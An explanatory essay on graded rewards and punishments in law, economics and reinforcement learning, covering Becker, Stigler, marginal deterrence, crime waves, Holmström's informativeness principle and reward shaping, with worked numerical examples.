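# Graded reward and punishment in incentive design and reward shaping

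## What is an incentive schedule, and in what ways can it be graded?

An incentive schedule is a rule that assigns a reward or punishment to each action or observable result. Examples include a table of speeding fines, a sales commission, the marking scheme of an exam, and the numerical scores used to train a game-playing program. A schedule is graded when it has several levels of consequence between the worst and the best. A flat schedule attaches the same consequence to everything, and an all-or-nothing schedule has only two levels, pass and fail.

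Several fields study such rules. Economists and legal scholars ask how fines and prison terms should vary with the offence. In their dictionary survey of that work, *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace it to Jeremy Bentham's writing of 1789 and say that little followed until Gary Becker's influential article of 1968. Other economists study how pay should vary with results. Computer scientists face a similar design problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In each field, the designer wants to know what behaviour a given schedule will produce, and a small model can provide much of the answer.

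### The basic model

A principal, such as an employer or a legislature, sets the schedule, and an agent, such as a worker or a citizen, acts under it. The agent's own net benefit from an action a, written b(a), is whatever the agent gains from the act itself minus the effort, time or money it takes. The consequence that the schedule attaches to the act, written T(a), is positive for a reward and negative for a punishment. The agent picks the action with the largest b(a) + T(a).

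Take two actions, x and y. The agent prefers x when

T(x) − T(y) > b(y) − b(x).

The left side is the gap the schedule creates between the two acts, and the right side is what the agent gives up by choosing x. Suppose a shopkeeper saves 30 by dumping rubbish instead of paying for its collection. A fine of 40 for dumping, a reward of 40 for using the collection service, or a fine of 20 combined with a reward of 20 will each change the shopkeeper's mind, because each creates a gap of 40, which is more than the 30 saved by dumping.

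It follows that adding the same constant to T for every action changes no choice among those actions, because the constant cancels from the left side. Only differences between levels do any selecting. (This assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to the agent at any level of wealth. A large enough lump sum might make someone too rich to care about the fine.)

The constant does matter when the agent can walk away. The schedule doesn't apply to leaving, so adding a sum to the payoff of every other action changes how those actions compare with leaving. Economists handle this with a participation constraint, which, in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, requires that the agent's expected utility from pay, minus the cost of effort, be at least as high as the agent could get elsewhere. In the simple case where the principal can observe and dictate effort, this constraint binds,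 so the best contract for the principal makes the agent exactly as well off as leaving would. A shopkeeper may close the shop under a schedule of fines but stay open under the equivalent rewards, even though both schedules lead to the same treatment of rubbish while the shop is open.

### When the principal sees only part of what happens

Most principals miss some of what agents do, but the model still applies if T(a) stands for the expected consequence. For a fine, that is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offender times the size of the fine.

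Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence. Suppose inspectors examine half of all firms and the fine for a violation is 100. Of the firms examined, courts wrongly clear one in ten violators and wrongly convict one in ten firms that complied. A violator then expects to pay 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, and a firm that complies expects to pay 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. The gap is 40, but would be 50 if courts made no mistakes. In the general form that Polinsky and Shavell give, a person breaks the rule when the gain exceeds the *difference* between the two expected fines, and either kind of error shrinks that difference. Wrongful convictions also affect the participation constraint. Even a firm that complies expects to pay 5, so some honest firms will stay out of the business.

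The principal can also choose what to observe. A regulator might fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or fine it only if the tank ruptures. If the tank has a one in ten chance of rupturing, a fine of 10 for using the tank and a fine of 100 for a rupture have the same expected value. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the smaller fine works better against companies with too few assets to pay the larger one, but that fining only ruptures spares the regulator from estimating how dangerous each tank is.

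### What the grading follows

An incentive schedule can be graded by the seriousness or quality of the act, so that a larger spill brings a larger fine and a better essay earns a higher mark. Grading penalties this way makes possible what economists call marginal deterrence, which means discouraging a worse offence by giving it a higher expected penalty than a lesser one.

The consequence of an act may instead depend on the person's record. A club, for example, might answer a first breach of its rules with a warning, a second with a fine and a third with expulsion, even if the act is the same each time. Penalties that start mild and rise with the number of violations are called graduated sanctions. The schedule becomes T(a, n), where n is the number of earlier violations. Even when a first breach brings only a warning, someone who looks ahead has a reason to avoid it, because the next breach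 will then bring a heavier penalty.

Grading by progress means rewarding or punishing an agent according to how far it has got with a task. For example, a client pays a builder part of the fee when the foundations are in and another part when the roof is on. Neither stage is worth much to the client without the rest of the house, so the payments reward progress towards the goal, whereas grading by quality rewards the result itself. Reward shaping applies grading by progress to reinforcement learning. Designers add intermediate rewards so that a learner reaches the intended behaviour sooner. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a maze in which the designer scores each position by its distance from the exit and rewards the learner for moving closer.

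Real schedules often combine these ways of grading. In a licence-points system, a driver gets more points for exceeding the limit by more, and points from earlier offences bring disqualification closer.

### Shapes, and an example with two workers

Schedules differ in shape, whatever the grading is based on. A flat schedule gives the same reward or punishment at every level of behaviour. A stepped schedule changes the amount at one or more thresholds and keeps it constant in between. A linear schedule changes the amount equally for each extra unit of behaviour. A curved schedule changes it by more or less with each extra unit.

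An example shows how much depends on the shape of the schedule. An employer can reward effort at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Ann's cost of reaching those levels is 0, 1, 3 and 6. Ben finds the work harder, and his costs are twice as high, at 0, 2, 6 and 12. Neither gets anything from the work except pay, so b(a) is minus the cost.

The employer offers a bonus of 5 to anyone who reaches level 2. Ann nets −1 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and −1 at level 3, so she chooses level 2. Ben would net −1 at level 2, so he does nothing. The employer then replaces the bonus with 2.5 per level. Ann now nets 1.5, 2 and 1.5 at the three levels and stays at level 2. Ben nets 0.5 at level 1 and would net a loss at any higher level, so he moves up to level 1. The table also shows a flat wage and a curve that steepens towards the top.

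| Schedule | Pay at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Ann chooses | Ben chooses | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Step at level 2 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Linear | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Steepening curve | 0, 1, 3.5, 7.5 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |

The flat wage costs the most and produces no effort, because it pays the same at every level. The linear schedule and the curve cost the same and produce the same total of three levels of effort, but the linear schedule gets some of that effort from Ben, while the curve gets all of it from Ann. Which is better depends on what the employer can use. If work at level 1 is worthless, as half a weld would be, the employer gets nothing for the 2.5 that Ben earns under linear pay.

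A bonus can cost less than linear pay even when the aim is to include Ben. The employer must offer a bonus of more than 6 to get him to level 2, and a bonus of 6.5 brings both workers there for a total of 13. Under linear pay, the rate must exceed 4 per level to make up for Ben's effort in going from level 1 to level 2. At a rate of 4.5, Ann goes on to level 3 and the total is 22.5. The bonus is cheaper here because it pays nothing for effort beyond the target.

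The participation constraint requires that each worker net at least as much as they could in another job. Suppose that amount is 1. Under linear pay Ann, who nets 2, stays, and Ben, who nets 0.5, leaves. A flat supplement of 0.5 at every level is just enough to keep him, and it changes neither worker's effort. Effort also depends on monitoring. If the employer notices work at level 2 or above only half the time, the bonus of 5 has an expected value of 2.5, which is less than Ann's cost of 3, so she stops making the effort as well.

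Liability law contains both a linear schedule and a stepped one. Under strict liability, a person who causes harm pays for it in full, however careful he was, so the payment rises with the harm. Under fault-based liability, he pays only if his conduct fell below a standard of care, so the payment jumps at that standard. Polinsky and Shavell describe two consequences of this step. Drivers who meet the standard pay nothing for the harm they cause, so they have no reason to consider the added risk of driving more miles. And where courts make mistakes about fault, people often have reason to take more care than is worthwhile, to make sure they aren't found at fault.

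Limits on payment can also change the shape of a schedule. In *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, Kadan and Swinkels (2004) study a principal who cannot pay less than a fixed minimum. The cheapest contract that induces a given level of effort then resembles a stock option. It pays the minimum up to a threshold of output and provides incentives only above that threshold.

### Three ways in which consequences select behaviour

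So far, Ann has known the schedule, compared four numbers and picked the largest. When agents choose deliberately like this, their choices depend on what they believe the schedule to be, so a penalty they haven't heard of doesn't deter them.

An agent can also arrive at a behaviour without knowing the schedule, by repeating acts that turned out well and avoiding those that turned out badly. A consequence then affects behaviour only after the agent has experienced it, which changes how schedules of different shapes compare. Suppose Ann knows nothing about the pay scheme and tries a little more effort. Under the bonus, level 1 costs her 1 and brings nothing, so she may well give up before trying level 2. Under linear pay, the same experiment leaves her 1.5 better off. The two schedules lead Ann to the same choice if she calculates, but they may not if she learns by trial and error.

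Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change which action is best, but it can change how quickly people learn to choose it. *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) starts from an experiment in which people guessed 500 times which of two events would occur. One event came up 70 percent of the time, so always guessing that event was the best policy. One group earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, a second received 2 and −2, and a third received 0 and −4. The difference was 4 points in every group, yet the first group, which could not lose points, guessed the more frequent event significantly less often than the other two.

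The next experiment provides evidence against the obvious explanation, that losses make people pay more attention. It compared payoffs of 6 and 2 with payoffs of −2 and −6 in 28 students, adjusting the starting balance so that the money at stake was the same. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both learned about as slowly as the earlier gains-only group, although one of them lost points on every trial. Erev and colleagues conclude that adding a constant to every payoff has a large effect when payoffs lie near zero and little effect once they are all far from it. The exact pattern should be treated with some caution because the samples were small and a point was worth about a third of a US cent, but the results do show that people can learn at different speeds from schedules with identical differences between payoffs.

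Finally, selection can work on a population in which no individual calculates or learns. Firms that happen to price well survive and others copy them. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that natural selection, the shaping of an individual's behaviour and the evolution of cultures all follow the same causal pattern. Evolutionary game theory models selection in populations mathematically, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the evolution it describes can be cultural rather than biological.

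Adding a constant to every payoff can matter here because it changes the ratio between them. Suppose half a population follows practice A, with a payoff of 1, and half follows practice B, with a payoff of 2, and each practice multiplies in proportion to its payoff. After one generation, B has two thirds of the population. Adding 100 to both payoffs reduces that share to 50.2 percent, so B still displaces A eventually, but far more slowly.

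### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a procedure by which a computer learns from the consequences of its actions. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of squares, with a charging point three squares to its right. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are to move left or right. After each move it receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. Ibrahim and colleagues give a simple reward function for tasks like this one, with +10 for a move that reaches the goal and −1 for any other move. A *policy* is a rule for what the robot does in each state, such as "always move right".

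The robot learns to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one move later counts for 90 percent of its full value, and a reward two moves later for 81 percent. Going straight to the charger earns −1, −1 and +10, so the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A robot that first wastes two moves going back and forth gets about 3.1.

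Ann dislikes effort whether or not her employer mentions it, but the robot has no cost b(a) unless the designer writes one into the reward, as with the −1 per move. The reward is also a single number, even when the designer cares about several things. Ibrahim and colleagues report a dispute over whether one number can ever be enough or whether rewards should have several components.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy here, because the robot collects a reward on every move and its behaviour determines how many moves it makes. If every reward in the corridor rises by 3, an ordinary move earns +2 and the final one +13. Going straight to the charger then gives a return of about 14.3, but pacing back and forth forever gives 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, which adds up to 20, so the best policy is never to reach the charger.

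## Why not give every offence the harshest penalty?

If inspectors catch half of all dumpers, a fine of 70 deters the shopkeeper who saves 30 by dumping rubbish, because the expected fine is 35. If they catch only one in a hundred, which takes far fewer inspectors, a fine of 3,500 gives the same expected fine. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning leads to the harshest available penalty for every offence, with a very small chance of capture.

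### Becker's argument

Gary Becker worked this out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He wrote society's loss from crime as

L = D + C + b × p × f × O.

O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do, net of what offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the size of the punishment in money terms. The factor b is what a punishment costs society for each unit that the offender loses. It is about zero for a fine, because the state receives what the offender pays. It is above 1 for prison, because the prisoner loses earnings and freedom and taxpayers pay for the guards.

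Suppose offenders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average result of a gamble. The number of offences then depends only on the product p × f. If the state halves p and doubles f, the product stays the same, and so do the number of offences, the harm and the cost of punishment, but C falls. The state can repeat this as long as a larger punishment is available. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, suggest the offender's entire wealth as the natural limit on a fine.

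Becker had reservations about this result. He cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect on the number of offences than the severity of punishment. In his model, this pattern means offenders like risk, and a tiny chance of a huge penalty deters such people less than a likely, moderate one. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe.

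For Becker, offenders who dislike risk strengthen the case for extreme penalties, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than the average loss would suggest. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine for such people is generally below the maximum. The two analyses differ because Becker's formula has no term for the burden of bearing a risk, whereas Polinsky and Shavell include it, since they count offenders' welfare as part of social welfare.

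### Stigler's reply

These reservations all apply to a single offence considered alone. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) pointed out that offenders also choose between offences. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. If assault and murder both bring execution, the law gives an attacker no reason to stop at assault.

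Stigler's remedy is marginal deterrence, which in his model requires expected penalties to rise at least as fast as expected gains. Suppose a thief has an 80 percent chance of getting away and loses the loot if the police catch him. Each extra 100 he steals adds 80 to his expected gain, so the fine must rise by at least 400, because a 20 percent chance of paying 400 costs him 80 on average.

The case for grading penalties is much older than the economics of crime. Montesquieu objected in 1748 to punishing highway robbers the same whether or not they killed their victims, and Bentham wanted the greater of two offences punished severely enough to make a person prefer the lesser. Cesare Beccaria argued in his 1764 book that savage punishments make criminals bolder, because they will commit several more crimes to escape the punishment for one (quoted in White, 2014, *On Beccaria, the Economics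 of Crime, and the Philosophy of Punishment*).

If robbery and murder carry the same penalty, a harsher penalty gives a robber more to gain by killing a witness. Suppose his chance of capture is 40 percent if the witness lives and 20 percent if he kills the witness. Killing the witness then reduces his expected penalty from 40 to 20 if the penalty is 100, and from 800 to 400 if the penalty is 2,000.

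In the early eighteenth century, England had something close to a uniform penalty for serious crime. Friedman writes in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* that it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the courts either freed convicted felons or hanged them.

### Theft, robbery and two offenders

Grading penalties has a drawback that is missing from Stigler's examples. Suppose the police in a town catch 20 percent of offenders, and the courts can impose a penalty of at most 2,000. Person A would gain 200 from a theft and 500 from a robbery. Person B would gain 150 from a theft and 300 from a robbery. Each commits at most one crime and keeps the gain even if caught.

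If both crimes carry the maximum, each has an expected penalty of 400. A would lose 200 by stealing but gain 100 by robbing, so A robs. B would lose by committing either crime, so B commits neither.

The courts then reduce the penalty for theft to 400, so the expected penalty is 80. A now nets 120 from theft and 100 from robbery, so A switches to theft. But B, who used to obey the law, nets 70 from theft and starts stealing too.

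Suppose a theft does 300 of harm and a robbery 3,000, and let s be the share of people who are like A, with everyone else like B. The harm per person is 3,000 × s under the maximum for both crimes and 300 under the graded schedule, where everybody steals. Grading therefore reduces total harm only if more than a tenth of people are like A. In a town of 1,000, grading doubles the harm from 150,000 to 300,000 if 50 people are like A, and halves it from 600,000 to 300,000 if 200 are.

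The courts cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different penalty for theft. A prefers theft to robbery only if the penalty for theft is below 500, and B abstains only if it is above 750. If B gained just 80 from theft, a penalty of 450 would deter B, because the expected penalty of 90 would exceed that gain, and A would still prefer theft to robbery. Whether grading draws in new offenders therefore depends on how much law-abiding people would gain from the lesser crime.

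Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, present this as one of two important objections to grading. They find the same objection in earlier work by Louis Wilde, whose *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* (1989) was published in a journal in 1992.

The conflict in the town exists only because of the maximum penalty. If the courts could punish robbery with more than 2,500, its expected penalty would exceed 500 and A would give up crime altogether. Heavier penalties for repeat offenders also leave less room below the maximum to punish worse crimes more severely, and *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* argues that pursuing both aims can make enforcement inconsistent.

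### A full range of acts

Many offenders choose from a range of acts. For example, a factory can dump any amount of waste, and the state seldom knows how much a particular factory saves by doing so. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models this situation, which *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crino, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) describes as the most general setting for studying marginal deterrence.

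In the model, an offender chooses an act of severity a ≥ 0. People differ in how much they gain from more severe acts, and the state cannot see these differences. The police detect acts of every severity at the same rate m, but the courts can attach a different penalty F(a) to each act, up to a fixed maximum. The expected penalty is e(a) = m × F(a), and each person picks the act that maximises their private benefit minus e(a). The state chooses m and F(a) to maximise total private benefits minus harm and the cost of enforcement. Without a maximum penalty, the state could get any pattern of behaviour it wanted with very little monitoring and enormous penalties.

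People who gain more from making an act more severe never choose milder acts than people who gain less. If a more severe act is worth the extra expected penalty to someone who gains little from the added severity, it is also worth it to someone who gains more.

How far an offender goes depends on how fast the expected penalty rises with the severity of the act. A factory keeps dumping waste as long as the next barrel saves it more than that barrel adds to the expected penalty. Suppose one type of factory dumps five barrels, and the state raises the expected penalty for five by 10 to get it to stop at four. If the penalty for six barrels stays the same, going from five to six now adds 10 less to the expected penalty than before, and some factories will move up to six instead of down to four. To prevent this, the state must also raise the expected penalty by 10 for six barrels, then for seven,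 and so on up to the worst possible offence.

Once the worst act carries the maximum penalty, the state can raise that act's expected penalty only by monitoring more. Since the police monitor all acts at the same rate, making the penalty schedule steeper anywhere costs money.

For less harmful acts, Mookherjee and Png want the expected penalty to rise more slowly than the harm. Suppose each extra barrel of waste a factory dumps adds as much to its expected penalty as it does to the harm. Every factory then dumps until the saving from a little more dumping equals the harm. If the state makes the penalty schedule slightly less steep at that point, the factory dumps slightly more, but society loses almost nothing because the factory's extra saving nearly matches the extra harm. The state can also lower the expected penalties for all worse acts by the same amount and so spend less on monitoring.

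Mookherjee and Png also conclude that some range of very minor acts should be legal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that dumping x barrels of waste does x² of harm, so that the harm rises at a rate of 2x and the first few litres do almost none. Suppose also that the savings on monitoring justify making the expected penalty rise at a rate 2 lower than this at every level, or 2x − 2. Below one barrel that rate is negative, so the state would have to pay factories to dump more. If the state rules out such payments, the best it can do is charge nothing, and dumping up to one barrel becomes legal. Above one barrel the expected penalty is (x − 1)², which is 4 for three barrels that do 9 of harm. With a detection rate of 20 percent, the actual fine for three barrels would be 20.

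The example depends on small acts doing very little harm. If every barrel, including the first, added 5 to the harm, each would add 3 to the expected penalty, and no amount of dumping would be legal.

Mookherjee and Png find that the expected penalty for more harmful acts may rise more slowly or faster than the harm, depending on how monitoring costs compare with the costs of prosecution and punishment. Costly prosecution is a reason for heavier penalties, because deterring an offence also saves the cost of dealing with the offender. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with an offence that does 1,000 of harm and has a 25 percent chance of detection. The best fine is 4,000 if imposing it costs nothing, and 4,500 if imposing it costs the state 500.

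All of this counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, as Becker did. Stigler objected, asking what evidence there is that society values the gains from murder, rape or arson. Counting the gain is easier to defend when it is a factory's savings or a driver's time. If the gains count for nothing, every extra barrel is a pure loss, and the argument for letting factories dump slightly more weakens. The state might still decide that the smallest amounts aren't worth the cost of policing.

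The model also predicts that expected penalties for all offences will be higher where the maximum penalty is higher, and lower where monitoring costs more. Crino and colleagues test these predictions on American prison sentences.

### Changing the chance of capture instead

In both the model and the example of the town, the police catch all offenders at the same rate. If they can choose a separate rate for each crime, the town doesn't need milder penalties. It gave theft an expected penalty of 80 by catching 20 percent of thieves and fining them 400 each, but it can reach the same 80 by catching 4 percent and fining them 2,000 each. A and B would make the same choices as before, and the town would spend less on police. Becker's argument then holds for each crime separately, and the courts can impose the maximum for both.

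Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1989; journal version 1992) finds that the best penalties depend on whether the state sets its enforcement effort separately for each act. If it does, the best penalties for different acts are equal. If one general level of effort instead fixes the same probability of capture for every act, penalties should differ, and they may rise more steeply with harm than they would if each person considered only a single crime.

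Suppose first that nobody in the town chooses between crimes, so that some people consider only theft and others only robbery. Polinsky and Shavell's rule for general enforcement sets each fine at the harm divided by the probability of capture, up to the maximum. The fine for theft is then 300 / 0.2 = 1,500. The fine for robbery would be 15,000, but the maximum is 2,000. The town has no reason to raise the fine for theft to 2,000 and employ fewer police, because fewer police would also weaken deterrence of robbery, where the fine cannot go any higher. General enforcement therefore justifies some grading even if nobody chooses between crimes. Now suppose that A can choose. If the fine for theft is 1,500, A still robs. To get A to steal instead, the courts must reduce that fine below 500, which makes the schedule steeper.

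Whether enforcement is general depends on how the police work. In Polinsky and Shavell's examples, an officer at the roadside may notice littering, speeding and running red lights, and a tax auditor may find several kinds of infraction in the same return. The authorities then can't easily choose a separate chance of capture for each offence. But the police can put more effort into pursuing kidnappers who kill their victims than into pursuing those who don't. An authority may also be able to vary its monitoring before it knows exactly what someone has done, if it has some sign of how serious the act is likely to be.

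Wilde likewise finds that this kind of comparison across crimes requires shared enforcement costs. His analysis covers punishments that are expensive to impose, such as prison. When one level of enforcement covers both crimes, at least one of them should carry the maximum penalty. If the penalties differ, the milder one need not go to the less harmful crime, though most people would expect it to.

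In *Hanged for a Sheep*, Friedman and Sjostrom (1993) ask whether the more serious crime should always carry the more severe punishment. According to Crino and colleagues, Friedman and Sjostrom found that the expected punishment should rise with the seriousness of the offence, but warned that the actual punishment need not. A serious crime that the police usually solve can carry a shorter sentence than a minor one they rarely solve and still have the larger expected penalty.

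Becker's figures for the United States in 1960 show how much the chance of conviction can matter. Convictions came to 57.9 percent of known murders and 13.0 percent of known burglaries. In state prisons, murderers served an average of 121.4 months before their first release and burglars 24.6. Murderers therefore served about five times as long, but their expected time served, which is the time served multiplied by the chance of conviction, was about 22 times as long. At these conviction rates, even a six-month term for murder would have meant a larger expected penalty than burglars faced. Becker warned that the conviction figures contain large errors, but the gap is wide enough to remain after substantial corrections.

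Varying the chance of detection instead of the penalty has a practical weakness, because anyone can look up the penalty for theft but few people know what share of thieves the police catch. If A doesn't know that the police have largely stopped looking for thieves, A will go on robbing instead of switching to theft.

### Crime waves

The savings from reduced detection also depend on employing fewer police. Bond and Hagerty point out that tax authorities, regulators and police forces hire their staff in advance and can't add to them at short notice. Once an authority has hired its staff, it saves nothing by paying less attention to lesser offences.

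In one model, two people can each commit a severe crime, a moderate crime or none. An authority sees an imprecise sign of what each has done, but it can investigate only one of them, so it investigates the one who looks worse.

Suppose a severe crime is worth 60 to each of two people, a moderate one is worth 30, and the maximum penalty is 100. If both behave alike, each has a 50 percent chance of being investigated. If one commits a severe crime while the other stays honest, the criminal's chance rises to 80 percent, so the expected penalty is 80 and the crime isn't worth committing. If both commit severe crimes, the expected penalty is only 50 and the crime is worth committing. Under the same penalties, therefore, two honest people stay honest and two serious criminals go on committing crimes. Bond and Hagerty call the high-crime outcome a crime wave.

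Suppose the authority reduces the penalty for moderate crime from 100 to 50. During a crime wave, someone who switches from severe to moderate crime looks better than the neighbour and so has, say, only a 32 percent chance of being investigated. The moderate crime nets 30 − 16 = 14, compared with 10 for the severe one, so people have a reason to switch. Under the old penalty, the moderate crime would have netted 30 − 32 = −2.

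The same reduction can do harm in a place without a crime wave. Suppose a severe crime is worth 75 to each person and a moderate one 37.5. If a person's neighbour is honest, the chance of investigation is 80 percent for a severe crime and 68 percent for a moderate one. Under maximum penalties, neither crime is worthwhile, and two honest people stay honest. If the penalty for moderate crime falls to 50, that crime brings an expected net gain of 3.5, and both people start committing it.

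Bond and Hagerty prove that in a crime wave there is always some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime that does more good than harm. In the low-crime outcome, the maximum penalty is often the better choice. The same penalties and people can produce either outcome, so an authority has to judge which one it faces before choosing a penalty schedule.

### Does the penalty have to match the harm?

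Marginal deterrence requires less than the principle that the punishment should fit the crime, which people often use to defend graded penalties. A prefers theft to robbery when the expected penalty for robbery exceeds that for theft by more than 300, the extra gain from robbery. With a 20 percent chance of capture, the actual penalties must differ by more than 1,500. This condition doesn't depend on the harm to the victims. The town's penalties of 400 for theft and 2,000 for robbery satisfy it, although robbery does ten times as much harm as theft and its penalty is only five times as large.

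According to White, Beccaria conflated two standards when he asked for punishments in proportion both to the harm done to society and to the motives that lead people to commit crimes. The standards roughly agree for simple theft, in which the thief gains about what the victim loses. They differ for violent crimes, which often harm the victim far more than they benefit the offender. A penalty large enough to outweigh the offender's gain may then be much smaller than one in proportion to the harm.

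A schedule that sets the expected fine equal to the harm for every act meets both standards, because anyone who does more harm can expect to pay correspondingly more. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, each gallon of waste does 100 of harm, and the expected fine rises from 100 for one gallon to 500 for five. But such a schedule needs a maximum fine high enough for the worst act, and a town that can't impose more than 2,000 can't impose the 15,000 its rule would require for robbery.

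A legislature may also want proportionate penalties for their own sake. Fining 4 percent of thieves 2,000 and fining 20 percent of them 400 both give an expected fine of 80, but each convicted thief pays five times as much under the first policy. Many people think it unfair to punish a few offenders more harshly because the police never catch the others. If jurors share that view and refuse to convict, fewer than 4 percent of thieves are fined, and the expected fine falls below the 80 that the legislature intended.

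## How should pay rise with results?

Unlike a court fining a factory for dumping five barrels of waste, an employer often can't see what a worker did, only a result that depends partly on luck. A salesperson may work hard all month and sell little because a large customer went bankrupt, while a lazy colleague lands a big order by chance. Economists call this the problem of hidden effort, or moral hazard.

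If the worker didn't mind risk, the employer could charge her a fixed fee and let her keep everything she produces, much as a taxi driver rents a cab and keeps the fares. She would then weigh her effort against everything it produces. But most people want extra pay for bearing risk, so pay that varies with luck costs the employer more than a steady wage that the worker values equally. A steady wage, however, gives her no reason to try.

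### Paying on evidence of effort

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) showed that the best compromise is for each result to raise or lower pay according to how strongly it indicates that the worker tried. The measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*, the chance of the result if she tries hard divided by its chance if she slacks. A ratio above 1 is evidence of effort, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of slacking.

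For a worker who chooses between just two levels of effort, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives a rule that amounts to

1 / u′(s) = λ + μ × (1 − 1/L).

Here s is the pay for a given result, L is that result's likelihood ratio, and u′(s) is the extra satisfaction the worker gets from one more unit of pay. The constants λ and μ take the values that make her just willing to accept the job and just willing to try hard.

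Suppose the worker's satisfaction from pay is the square root of the amount, so each extra unit of money adds less satisfaction than the one before. Trying hard lowers her satisfaction by 2.8 units, and another job would give her 7.2 units. The last column of the table shows the cheapest pay schedule that gets her to try hard.

| Result | Chance if she tries | Chance if she slacks | Likelihood ratio | Pay |
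|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 25 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 1 | 100 |
| High | 50% | 10% | 5 | 144 |

The middle result is equally likely whether the worker works hard or slacks, so the employer pays 100 for it, the fixed wage it would pay if it could see her effort. The low result is evidence of slacking, so her pay for it gives her 5 fewer units of satisfaction than that wage would, while her pay for the high result gives her 2 more. The schedule costs the employer 107 on average, and the extra 7 compensates her for bearing risk.

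This calculation doesn't include what the results are worth to the employer, and a better result isn't always stronger evidence of hard work. Suppose a hard worker usually sells 2 units in a bad season and 4 in a good one, while a slacker usually sells 1 and 3. Sales of 3 are then a sign of a slacker in a good season, so the rule sets lower pay for 3 than for 2. Holmström calls this outcome implausible in practice. It also can't work if the worker can destroy output, because she would throw away the third unit to get the higher pay.

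The rule doesn't imply any particular shape of schedule either. In an example Holmström gave in 1979, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run on average, and his pay rises more and more steeply the longer it runs. He gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time and 9/16 if it lasts twice that long. Holmström notes that other assumptions easily produce a straight line, a curve that flattens out, or a schedule with two peaks.

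The same reasoning determines what else pay should depend on. Holmström proved that additional information improves the contract if and only if it reveals something about effort that the result does not. The repairman should therefore earn more when the machine fails because of a part outside his control than when it fails because of a part he maintains. Colleagues' results can also be useful because they help show whether the whole market was bad.

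Sometimes this is an argument against grading. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglar takes. The size of the loss then gives no further information about the precautions. An insurer that doesn't mind risk should charge the same deductible for every burglary and cover the rest, because a deductible that rose with the loss would expose the homeowner to more risk for the same incentive.

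*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that the original result depends on a mathematical shortcut that compares only adjacent levels of effort. This shortcut can miss cases where a worker is most tempted to stop trying altogether.

### A rare, harsh penalty

In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (1999, written in 1975), Mirrlees showed that an employer can sometimes come as close as it likes to the ideal outcome, in which the worker tries hard and bears no risk. The employer does this by punishing only terrible results, but very severely.

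Suppose results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 10 if the worker tries and on 9 if she slacks. A result of 6 is about 33 times as likely if she slacks as if she tries, and a result of 4 is about 245 times as likely. The employer pays a fixed wage but imposes a penalty if the result falls below a cutoff. The table shows how large the penalty must be, in multiples of the cost of effort, to make trying worthwhile.

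| Cutoff | Chance of a penalty if she tries | Chance if she slacks | Penalty needed | Expected loss if she tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.9% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.02 |

As the cutoff falls, the penalty grows, but a hard worker's chance of suffering it shrinks even faster. The employer has to compensate her only for her expected loss, which approaches zero. Mirrlees's penalty is rare so that people who work hard are seldom punished, whereas Becker's large fines are rare in order to save money on policing.

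The lowest cutoff in the table requires a penalty 759 times the cost of the effort. A worker with modest savings can't pay that much, and the law usually protects her from having to. Economists call this limit on her losses limited liability. If the largest possible penalty is 10, the cutoff can't go below about 7.8, and the expected loss stays at about 0.14.

The employer must also know the distribution of the noise very precisely. Suppose that once in a thousand months a flood ruins the result however hard the worker tries. With a cutoff of 6, a hard worker's expected loss then rises from 0.02 to 0.78, which is worse than under the mildest scheme in the table. A thousand months is over 80 years, so few employers could learn from experience how often such events happen.

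### Paying only above a threshold

Robert Innes (1990) studied workers who don't mind risk but can't be paid less than zero. Because the employer can't impose penalties, it has to rely on bonuses, which work best when tied to the strongest evidence of effort.

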